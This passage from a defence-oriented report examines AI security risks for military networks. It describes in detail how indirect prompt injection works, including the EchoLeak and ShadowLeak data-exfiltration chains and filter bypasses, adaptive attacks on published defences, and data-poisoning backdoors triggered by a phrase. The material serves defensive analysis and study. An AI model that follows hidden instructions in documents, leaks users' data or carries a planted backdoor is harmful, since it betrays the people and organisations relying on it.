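Precautions that rely on an attacker running out of patience are therefore losing value, while those that make an action impossible remain effective. For example, the high side of a data diode has no light source, so it cannot send data back through the diode however many times an attacker tries. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, provided that a person or an automated system is watching and can respond quickly. The FBI wants basic responses, such as cancelling a stolen password, to happen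 automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards.

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* summarises the official British view that AI helps attackers in the near term and may strengthen defences later. This seems right on average, but the balance between attackers and defenders will be different for a new cloud service than for a 1980s radar.

### Old military systems

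Finding flaws before attackers do helps defenders only if they can repair them. Old military systems can be hard to repair because the original supplier may have closed, nobody may have the complete source code, and new software for an aircraft may need months of safety tests. A serious flaw that AI finds in an afternoon could therefore remain unrepaired for years. Attackers would also have reason to steal the defenders' list of unrepaired flaws.

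An old system can become less safe when a component it shares with modern software is fixed, because the published fix helps attackers find the flaw in every copy that lacks it. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit and a ship installs updates every 90 days, the ship may be vulnerable for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the ship may be vulnerable for 89 days. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

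The attacker's advantage is limited here too. An attacker has to reach a system to exploit its flaws, and a copy of the software helps in finding them efficiently. A program written for a single type of radar is not on sale, so its owners may be able to examine it with AI when attackers can't, unless someone steals a copy. A program's age alone gives it little protection, because a model can learn to read an obsolete programming language faster than a new recruit can.

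Owners who cannot repair a flaw can still keep attackers from reaching it. They could put a strict gateway in front of the radar that accepts only the few kinds of message the radar needs, or they could remove the link. They should search an old system for flaws with AI before connecting it to anything new, and design the connection around the flaws they cannot fix. An unpatched system that anyone can reach from the internet is now a very bad risk, but it may be safe enough to keep if it sits behind a one-way link.

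### The networks that control nuclear weapons

American officials worry that AI could break into the communications networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. In the summer of 2026, the administration called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies. It told them that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to break into these networks or other classified systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article also says agencies have paid for tests of whether a hostile AI system could crack nuclear codes.

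There is no public evidence that any AI model has got into such a network, and the officials did not say that one had. An attacker could do great harm without launching a weapon, for example by delaying a message in a crisis or making commanders doubt a genuine one.

The government's review exempts open models, including many from Chinese companies. An executive who had heard the details said this made no sense, because open models could be just as dangerous. The government may have little choice, since it can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. But attackers can use models the government hasn't reviewed, so the safety of these networks still depends mainly on having few routes into them. An AI system that reads their traffic would add a route, and saving staff time would not justify adding it.

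## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in what an AI system reads

An attacker can influence an AI system without exploiting a flaw in its code, by writing instructions into a document, email or web page that the system may read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from a third party's text and not from the user. Developers have made these attacks much harder in the past two years, but nobody has found a complete remedy.

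### How a document can give orders

A language model receives its instructions and the text it is asked to read as one sequence of tokens, and it treats them differently only because of its training. For example, a logistics officer might ask an assistant to summarise ten supplier reports, the seventh of which contains a sentence telling AI systems to describe that supplier's deliveries as punctual. The model receives that sentence in the same way as the officer's request.

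Marine Corps Times reports that attackers sometimes hide instructions in white or tiny text. An officer reading the document may see only an empty margin, while the software extracts the words as usual.

Criminals already hide instructions for AI agents on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A spy could hide different instructions on a page about ship movements or spare parts, and the Gemini model on GenAI.mil could read them because it can draw on Google Search results.

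### Why the NCSC thinks the problem may be permanent

In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues against likening the two attacks, a comparison many web developers find natural. In both, a system treats outside data as a command. But a database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart whatever a visitor types. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no separate place for data.

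Developers have tried to detect hidden instructions, train models to give them less weight and mark which parts of the input are data. David C objects that all three methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. There is therefore a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that a less trusted party tricks into using its permissions. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually prevent this by having the program check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't check this reliably, because text from every source arrives in the same stream.

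Designers should then assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use the model's tools. David C recommends limiting those tools with ordinary code, and passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

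This explains well why nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query inside the model. It is less certain as a prediction, because it concerns current models and someone may yet design one that handles instructions separately. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, even though the company has commercial reasons to be optimistic.

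David C's article is, if anything, too optimistic about SQL injection. It describes the flaw as rare in websites now, yet MITRE ranked it second among software weaknesses in 2025. SQL injection has lasted nearly 30 years despite having an easy, reliable fix, so prompt injection, which has no such fix, could last longer.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential information from an organisation by sending one email. The email targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's messages and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

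The email carried no attachment or malicious software. It read like a normal business request to the employee who received it, but its instructions were meant for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search then retrieved the email along with internal documents, and all of this text went into the model's input. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive details and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

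The employee didn't have to click on anything. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and the only visible sign would have been something like a broken image. Anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf was at risk, including emails and internal files.

Microsoft already had a filter for hidden instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which the software could load images. The researchers got past all three. They got past the approved list by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

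Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, so customers had to do nothing. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The EchoLeak attackers were researchers in a controlled test, and Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data, so Reddy and Gujral overstate slightly when they call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use.

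A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an organisation monitoring only its own computers and network might not have seen it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

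Both attacks needed outside text, private data and a way to send data out in the same session. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft, however well the hidden instructions worked on the model. Microsoft could quickly protect every Copilot customer by changing its own servers, but a quick repair is harder on a defence network such as SIPRNet, where someone has to carry the fix in and install it.

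### What isolation leaves exposed

The final step of EchoLeak would fail on an isolated network, because a request for an image on the public internet could not leave the network. The US Army relies on a weaker kind of isolation for Ask Sage, a tool that gives soldiers access to models from several companies. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for it, according to Marine Corps Times. Users can restrict which Army data the models may reach, and the tool keeps that data separate from users' prompts and outside sources. This separation depends on software and its configuration, so it is less certain than having no physical connection.

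Liav Caspi, a former member of Israel's military cyberwarfare unit, compared a successful injection there to an insider locked in one room, who "can't leave the room or carry out sensitive information". Caspi co-founded a company that had found a flaw of this kind in Copilot, and has no contract with the Army. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the company had stopped every attack on it. His claim is hard to verify, because the company would not have counted any attack it missed.

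Hidden instructions can still make an AI agent destroy or falsify data inside a network, even if the agent can't send anything out. Caspi mentions deleted records and biased decisions. An agent with permission to manage stock records could change a quantity, and one that files documents could copy a restricted report into a folder open to the whole headquarters, where a spy with ordinary access could read it.

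False analysis may be the more serious danger, because it leaves no obvious trace. Suppose an analyst on SIPRNet asks for a summary of 30 foreign news articles, and one contains an instruction to describe a certain brigade's movements as routine. The analyst gets a fluent summary with no warning about the brigade. No file has left the network, and no program has behaved unusually. Intelligence work is especially exposed, since analysts often import a text because an adversary wrote it. Rebuilding the file at the gateway does not remove the instruction.

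The attacker gets no reply from an isolated network and may not know whether the instruction worked, but they may not need a reply. If they wanted to keep a patrol in port, they can watch whether it sails. Stolen information can also leave the network later, in a summary that staff export to an ally.

### Training, marking and filtering

The easiest defences to add try either to make the model ignore hidden instructions or to remove them before the model reads them. Their developers have often reported that almost no attacks succeed. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences and broke most of them. Two of the 12 were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's rules, and the other ten dealt with prompt injection.

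In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier results to weak tests. Many developers had tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, and some had trained their defences on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. Their software generated possible wordings, measured how close each came to working, kept the better ones and tried again. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

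| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repetition | Labels the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% for both methods tested |
| Training | Shows the model many examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them | 96% against MetaSecAlign; every case tried against StruQ |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% against three filters, 71% against a fourth |
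| Secret check | Runs a hidden test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as it did with MetaSecAlign. Attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time on the standard version of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks while some of the data it reads contains hostile instructions. The model had learned to resist attacks like those in its training examples, but the adaptive software found other attacks that worked. Nasr and colleagues say that training works better when developers keep generating new attacks throughout the process.

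Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office rules, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate documents. Combining several filters did not solve this problem. It is likely to be worse in a military organisation, whose manuals and orders consist largely of instructions. Filters are still worth having because they are inexpensive and stop careless attackers, but a buyer shouldn't rely on them to stop careful ones.

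The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different products. The tests also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. Someone attacking SIPRNet wouldn't get that score from the live system, but they could buy the same filter, or a similar one, and practise on it.

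Newer models also seem harder to attack with automated methods. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two automated attackers, both trained by trial and error, found no successful attack against the most capable models. OpenAI, however, has reported success with GPT-Red, an internal model that learned by playing against itself. University researchers may therefore be falling behind, while an organisation with a large laboratory's resources, such as a major intelligence service, is not.

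People are also still better than software at finding some of these attacks. On a subset of the scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded in every scenario.

### Separating the model that plans from the one that reads

If no one can reliably make a model ignore hidden instructions, designers can keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models for this, one privileged and one quarantined. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

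Suppose an officer types "Find the notes from Tuesday's maintenance meeting and send a summary to Major Lee". The planning model receives this request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Major Lee. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the notes to the second model, which has no tools and can only return text. The software records that the summary came from the notes. Before sending the summary, it can check a policy, such as whether Major Lee may see everything in the notes.

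If the notes contain an instruction to send them to somebody else, the reading model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything. The planning model, which chose the recipient, never receives the instruction. This design is the closest thing yet to a parameterised query for AI agents, because it fixes the structure of the command before the data arrives. The protection is in the ordinary program around the models, so it doesn't depend on their training.

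With CaMeL, hidden text can still lead the reading model to leave a cracked rotor blade out of the summary, and Major Lee will receive the false version in an authorised message. CaMeL is also unsuitable for an officer who wants an agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The planning model can prepare for several possible findings, but it can't add a step because of something in the notes.

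Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than marking or repetition and reduces usefulness only slightly. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Five of its ten designers also worked on that study, so a determined attack on CaMeL by independent researchers would be valuable.

The protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The researchers asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and hid an instruction in the database.

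The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted requests and outside data between agents through separate channels.

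They then compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, using five different models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Even at 0.2%, someone who understands the gap can exploit it deliberately, as the applicant example shows. Multi-CaMeL made the agents somewhat less useful, though the strongest models lost little.

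Even if two contractors each deliver a secure agent, a defence organisation can't assume that the two are secure together. It needs to check how text travels between them and whether the second agent can identify which parts came from outside.

Microsoft has a related design called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as using information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what may happen to it. Military classification applies the same principle when a document's sources determine who may receive it. The software also has to track whether a source is trustworthy, because a public web page may contain no secrets and still be unfit to influence an order.

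### Human approval

Another safeguard is to have a person approve an agent's actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with CISA, the NSA and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends requiring human approval for important decisions and having ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

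If a person must approve every action, an agent that proposes 600 actions a day creates five hours of work, assuming a careful check takes 30 seconds. Staff who have approved 500 harmless actions are unlikely to study the next one closely. It makes more sense to require approval only when an action is hard to undo or sends data somewhere new, and to let the agent do harmless things, such as reading a permitted file, without approval.

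Ordinary software, rather than the model, should show the approver the actual recipient, files and quantities. If the model describes the action, hidden instructions can influence the description too, and a request to send a roster to a stranger may appear as a routine update. The software could also show which outside documents the agent read before making the request.

Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak. The data left while Copilot's answer to the employee's question was loading, so there was no action for anyone to approve. Approval also does little against false analysis, because a commander can reject a bad recommendation but cannot easily notice a missing paragraph in a summary.

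The agencies say in their guidance that controls on input can "partially mitigate" the risks, and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Much of the paperwork done on GenAI.mil fits that description. But the advice is hard to reconcile with giving tools to the models that the Pentagon is putting on classified networks. The NSA, which helped write the advice, is part of the same department.

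### Success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded (8,648 of 272,000). Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in about half of the 41 scenarios, so changing supplier would not necessarily stop an attacker.

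Attack success rates against the most resistant models have since fallen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, a slightly older Anthropic model, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Other companies' models were much more vulnerable. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others.

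Because the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, Pentagon staff depend on the other companies' models. The versions on Pentagon networks may have extra safeguards, and Gray Swan's figures do not come from tests of GenAI.mil. But officials who read that AI models now resist 99.9% of injections should check which model achieved that rate.

The Fable 5.1 result comes from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that competition participants devised against other models. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse against attacks tailored to them, so it reports only on models that the competitions had not targeted. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but the 0.1% does not measure how often an attacker who had studied Fable 5.1 would succeed.

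The results for Opus 5 show how much the choice of attacks can matter. When the model came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the later system card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, Opus 5's rate is 4.8%. Anthropic also changed some test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

The success rate of these attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. In results for Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February and VentureBeat summarised, all 200 attempts against a restricted coding agent failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 was also more vulnerable on graphical interfaces, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.0% when it used tools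 directly. An organisation that can connect an agent through a narrow tool should probably do so rather than let it control a screen.

Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce how often these attacks succeed. For a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate from 31.5% per attempt to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. Opus 5 then resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is progress, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, it could still be vulnerable in about 2% of them.

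Attacks on products in use have continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude's browser extension, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

### A persistent attacker

An attacker who can try many times is likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of working. If hostile documents succeed at that rate, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With about 3,000 documents, the chance rises to 95%. If developers made the model ten times more resistant, the attacker would need 10,000 documents to get back to 63%. Sending 10,000 emails costs very little, and a language model can word each one differently.

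Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Nearly every attack seems to fail in some situations, so repeating an attack gains less than the formula predicts.

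The same lack of independence makes a successful attack more damaging, because a text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others with the same settings. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to 1,000 inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. GenAI.mil has more than a million users and only a few models, so a single malicious text could affect many offices at once.

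A state can also buy access to the commercial version of a model, imitate the target's documents and tools, and test thousands of wordings without sending anything to the Pentagon. The military version will differ somewhat, so some texts that worked in these tests will fail against it. But the state will already have discarded the wordings that failed in testing, so it no longer has to rely on a one in 1,000 chance with each document it sends. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is refining an attack, but an attacker who has tested thoroughly in private will cause fewer of them.

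The attack success rate an organisation can accept depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. An office might accept a rate of 0.1% for an assistant that drafts summaries, if staff check the important claims against the sources. If an agent can change fuel orders, its owners should expect an attack to succeed eventually and use ordinary software to reject any change above a fixed quantity.

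## Choosing, training and supplying the model

Hostile documents threaten a model that is already in use. An attacker can also interfere earlier, while a company is gathering training data, storing the finished weights or writing the software that runs them. Buyers create other risks when they train a model on secrets or depend on a single supplier.

### Poisoned data, altered weights and vulnerable software

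Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. AI companies take much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that models learn from. Companies then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which outside contractors often write. A foreign intelligence service could try to place someone among these contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

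Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary tests may therefore miss it.

An attacker who can access the finished weights can alter the model without poisoning the original training data. They can train it a little further on their own examples and replace the original file with the altered one under the same name. A digital signature reveals the change only if the supplier signed the file before the attacker reached it.

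The weights also need ordinary software to run them, including a server program, drivers and many shared components. A flaw in any of these can give an attacker control of the machine, as Log4Shell did, even if the model itself is trustworthy. Exploiting such a flaw is probably the easiest of these attacks, because the attacker needs no knowledge of AI and can use a flaw that somebody else has published.

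### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a backdoor may need very few poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They used about 20 tokens of training text for each weight, so the larger models were trained on more text.

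Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size. For the largest model, that was a tiny share of the training text:

```
250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens
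420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%
```

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a figure from one earlier experiment, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 malicious documents to poison the largest model. Few attackers could get that many into a training set, but almost anyone could write 250.

The researchers also trained an existing model further so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

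Gibberish is a fairly mild result, but it could still disrupt a headquarters. Anthropic points out that someone could put the trigger on web pages to make a model useless whenever it retrieves them. An enemy could also put the trigger in messages it expected an AI system to summarise. A backdoor that subtly changes an answer would be worse, because people would be less likely to notice it. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model treat chosen words as negative. An analyst might not notice a similar slant against one foreign commander.

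The study did not show that an attacker could do this to a commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, probably far fewer than the most capable models have, and the researchers did not test complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. They also did not check whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In the study, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

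Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. It says attackers already struggled to get any particular page into a training set, and one who could do that could also make the page longer. Defenders can also inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. This is a good argument when the defender is the company that trains the model, but it is less reassuring for a defence ministry that receives only the finished weights and never sees the data.

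### Searching for hidden triggers

A buyer cannot find a trigger by trying every phrase. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Getting close to the trigger may not reveal it either, because the backdoored models in Souly and colleagues' study usually behaved normally when they received a similar phrase.

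The training company has a better chance, because it can search the data for suspicious documents before using them. But filtering has limits too. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 method that taught a model to respond to a secret prompt without the prompt or the response appearing in the training data, so a filter would find nothing obviously suspicious.

After training, researchers can try to trigger the model's hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers held a competition to find backdoors that bypass chat models' safety training. Souly and colleagues still list detection among the problems for future work. A buyer who has the weights could also train the model further on trusted text to try to weaken any backdoor. This costs money, may make the model worse and invalidates the supplier's signature, and the buyer would not know whether it had worked.

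Until detection is more reliable, confining the model gives better protection than relying on a test that finds no problems. Buyers can also check the model's important answers against other sources.

### Training models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. The report drew immediate criticism, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). The main worry is that a model trained on a top-secret document could reveal it to anyone inside the network who asks the right question, even though people with a top-secret clearance may see such a document only if their work requires it.

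Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, said that compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing secrets among small groups, "goes out the window" if everyone's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets. In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology, but could ask the assistant for those agents' real names.

These divisions are hard to restore after training. Nobody can reliably identify the weights that hold the China reports, so an administrator can't disable those weights for the Iraq analyst. Developers can train the model to refuse questions about the reports, but users often find ways around such refusals. If the agency later has to withdraw a report, it may need to retrain the model without that report.

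The alternative to training a model on secrets is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches them when needed. The software divides documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning. When an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the libraries that analyst may use and gives the model copies of the relevant passages. If the analyst has no access to libraries on China, a question about China retrieves nothing. Once the model has answered, the system can delete the question and the copies.

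The main advantage of retrieval is that ordinary code enforces permissions before the model receives any text. Administrators can also remove a document or a user's access the same day. But the software has to check the rights of the person asking. If it searches with its own account, which can often read everything, it can return documents that person isn't allowed to see, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. The software also has to apply permission changes promptly, or someone who moved to another job last month may still have their old access. A simple test is to ask the same question from two accounts with different rights and compare the answers.

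Retrieval also exposes permissions that were already too loose. A sensitive folder that everyone at a headquarters can open may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look, but an AI system can find it in seconds. Administrators should correct these permissions before they connect the system, and the corrections may take longer than the installation.

Several of the people German interviewed sell systems of this kind. Raymond runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for retrieval, and Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, put the market at about $2 billion. They therefore have a commercial reason to stress the danger of training on secrets. But the advantage of retrieval comes from where it enforces permissions, and a buyer can verify this without trusting the seller.

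Training lets a model learn an agency's jargon and notice patterns across thousands of reports, whereas retrieval gives it only a few passages at a time. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that learns too little can't do its job. One compromise is to train a separate model for each group of users with the same access rights. This could work for one large group, but ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access, and no agency will train that many models.

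A reasonable rule is to train a model only on material that all its users may see, and to retrieve everything else. The agency should give the weights the same classification and restrictions as the training data, because anyone who steals them may be able to extract some of the secrets in that data.

### Aggregation

Permissions on individual documents do not prevent aggregation, in which several harmless facts together reveal something sensitive. For example, a logistics clerk on NIPRNet might be allowed to read a ship's fuel order, a request for cold-weather clothing, a list of cancelled leave and a booking for a harbour pilot. Although each document is unclassified, together they suggest that the ship will soon sail north, and perhaps on which day.

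Until recently, finding connections across many documents took a patient person who already suspected something. A thousand documents contain 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many to compare by hand. An AI system can search them all for connections to a question, and may combine facts even when the user only wanted a summary. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raised a related concern in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) about AI tools that aggregate data for intelligence collection abroad or to build consumer profiles at home.

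American rules already allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. But nobody can list all the revealing combinations in advance. Officials can start with the secrets they most want to protect, such as sailing dates, and identify which ordinary records would reveal them. They can then keep some of those records in separate libraries, so that nobody can search them all with a single question. Separating the records will sometimes prevent a planner from getting a useful answer.

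Security staff can also give an AI system only unclassified records and ask it to work out a secret they already know. If it succeeds, an enemy who steals those records could probably do the same. This is a good use of AI for defence, but the test and its results belong on a classified network. The test can't stop an enemy from using its own models to combine facts that are already public.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

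The Pentagon's difficulties with Anthropic show how long it can take to replace a model. Claude ran on the classified networks under a 2024 arrangement with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, so the department relied on three companies for one model. Emil Michael told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake, even without a dispute, because another company's model might overtake it.

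On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The deadline was 2 September. Eight days later, Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move. The switch on Palantir's Maven system had finished months earlier, and he expected to complete the rest by the end of September.

A department with an enormous budget and an order from senior leaders needed more than six months to switch models, so a smaller ministry should plan for at least as long. Copying in a new set of weights can take less than an hour, but staff also have to get security approval, adapt their prompts and tools, and test whether the new model works as well as the old one.

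Michael proposes using several models, which makes it easier to drop one. But each extra model needs its own approval and updates, and gives attackers another target. Models from different suppliers may also share a weakness, because they may run on the same cloud service and are all trained on much of the same public web. One set of poisoned pages could therefore affect several models. For most organisations, it seems sensible to keep one main model and one tested replacement.

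### The case for and against designating Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was a significant supply-chain risk.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the department's reasons, which come largely from a memo by Michael. He cited the company's refusal, its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture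 of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It also argued that Congress wrote the law to target hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company that openly enforces its contract.

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA.

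The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old version forever. The judges also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

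Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words in the law such as "sabotage" refer to deliberate, deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract is not one. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA makes a similar criticism. Many of its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in the outcome.

The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed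 rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

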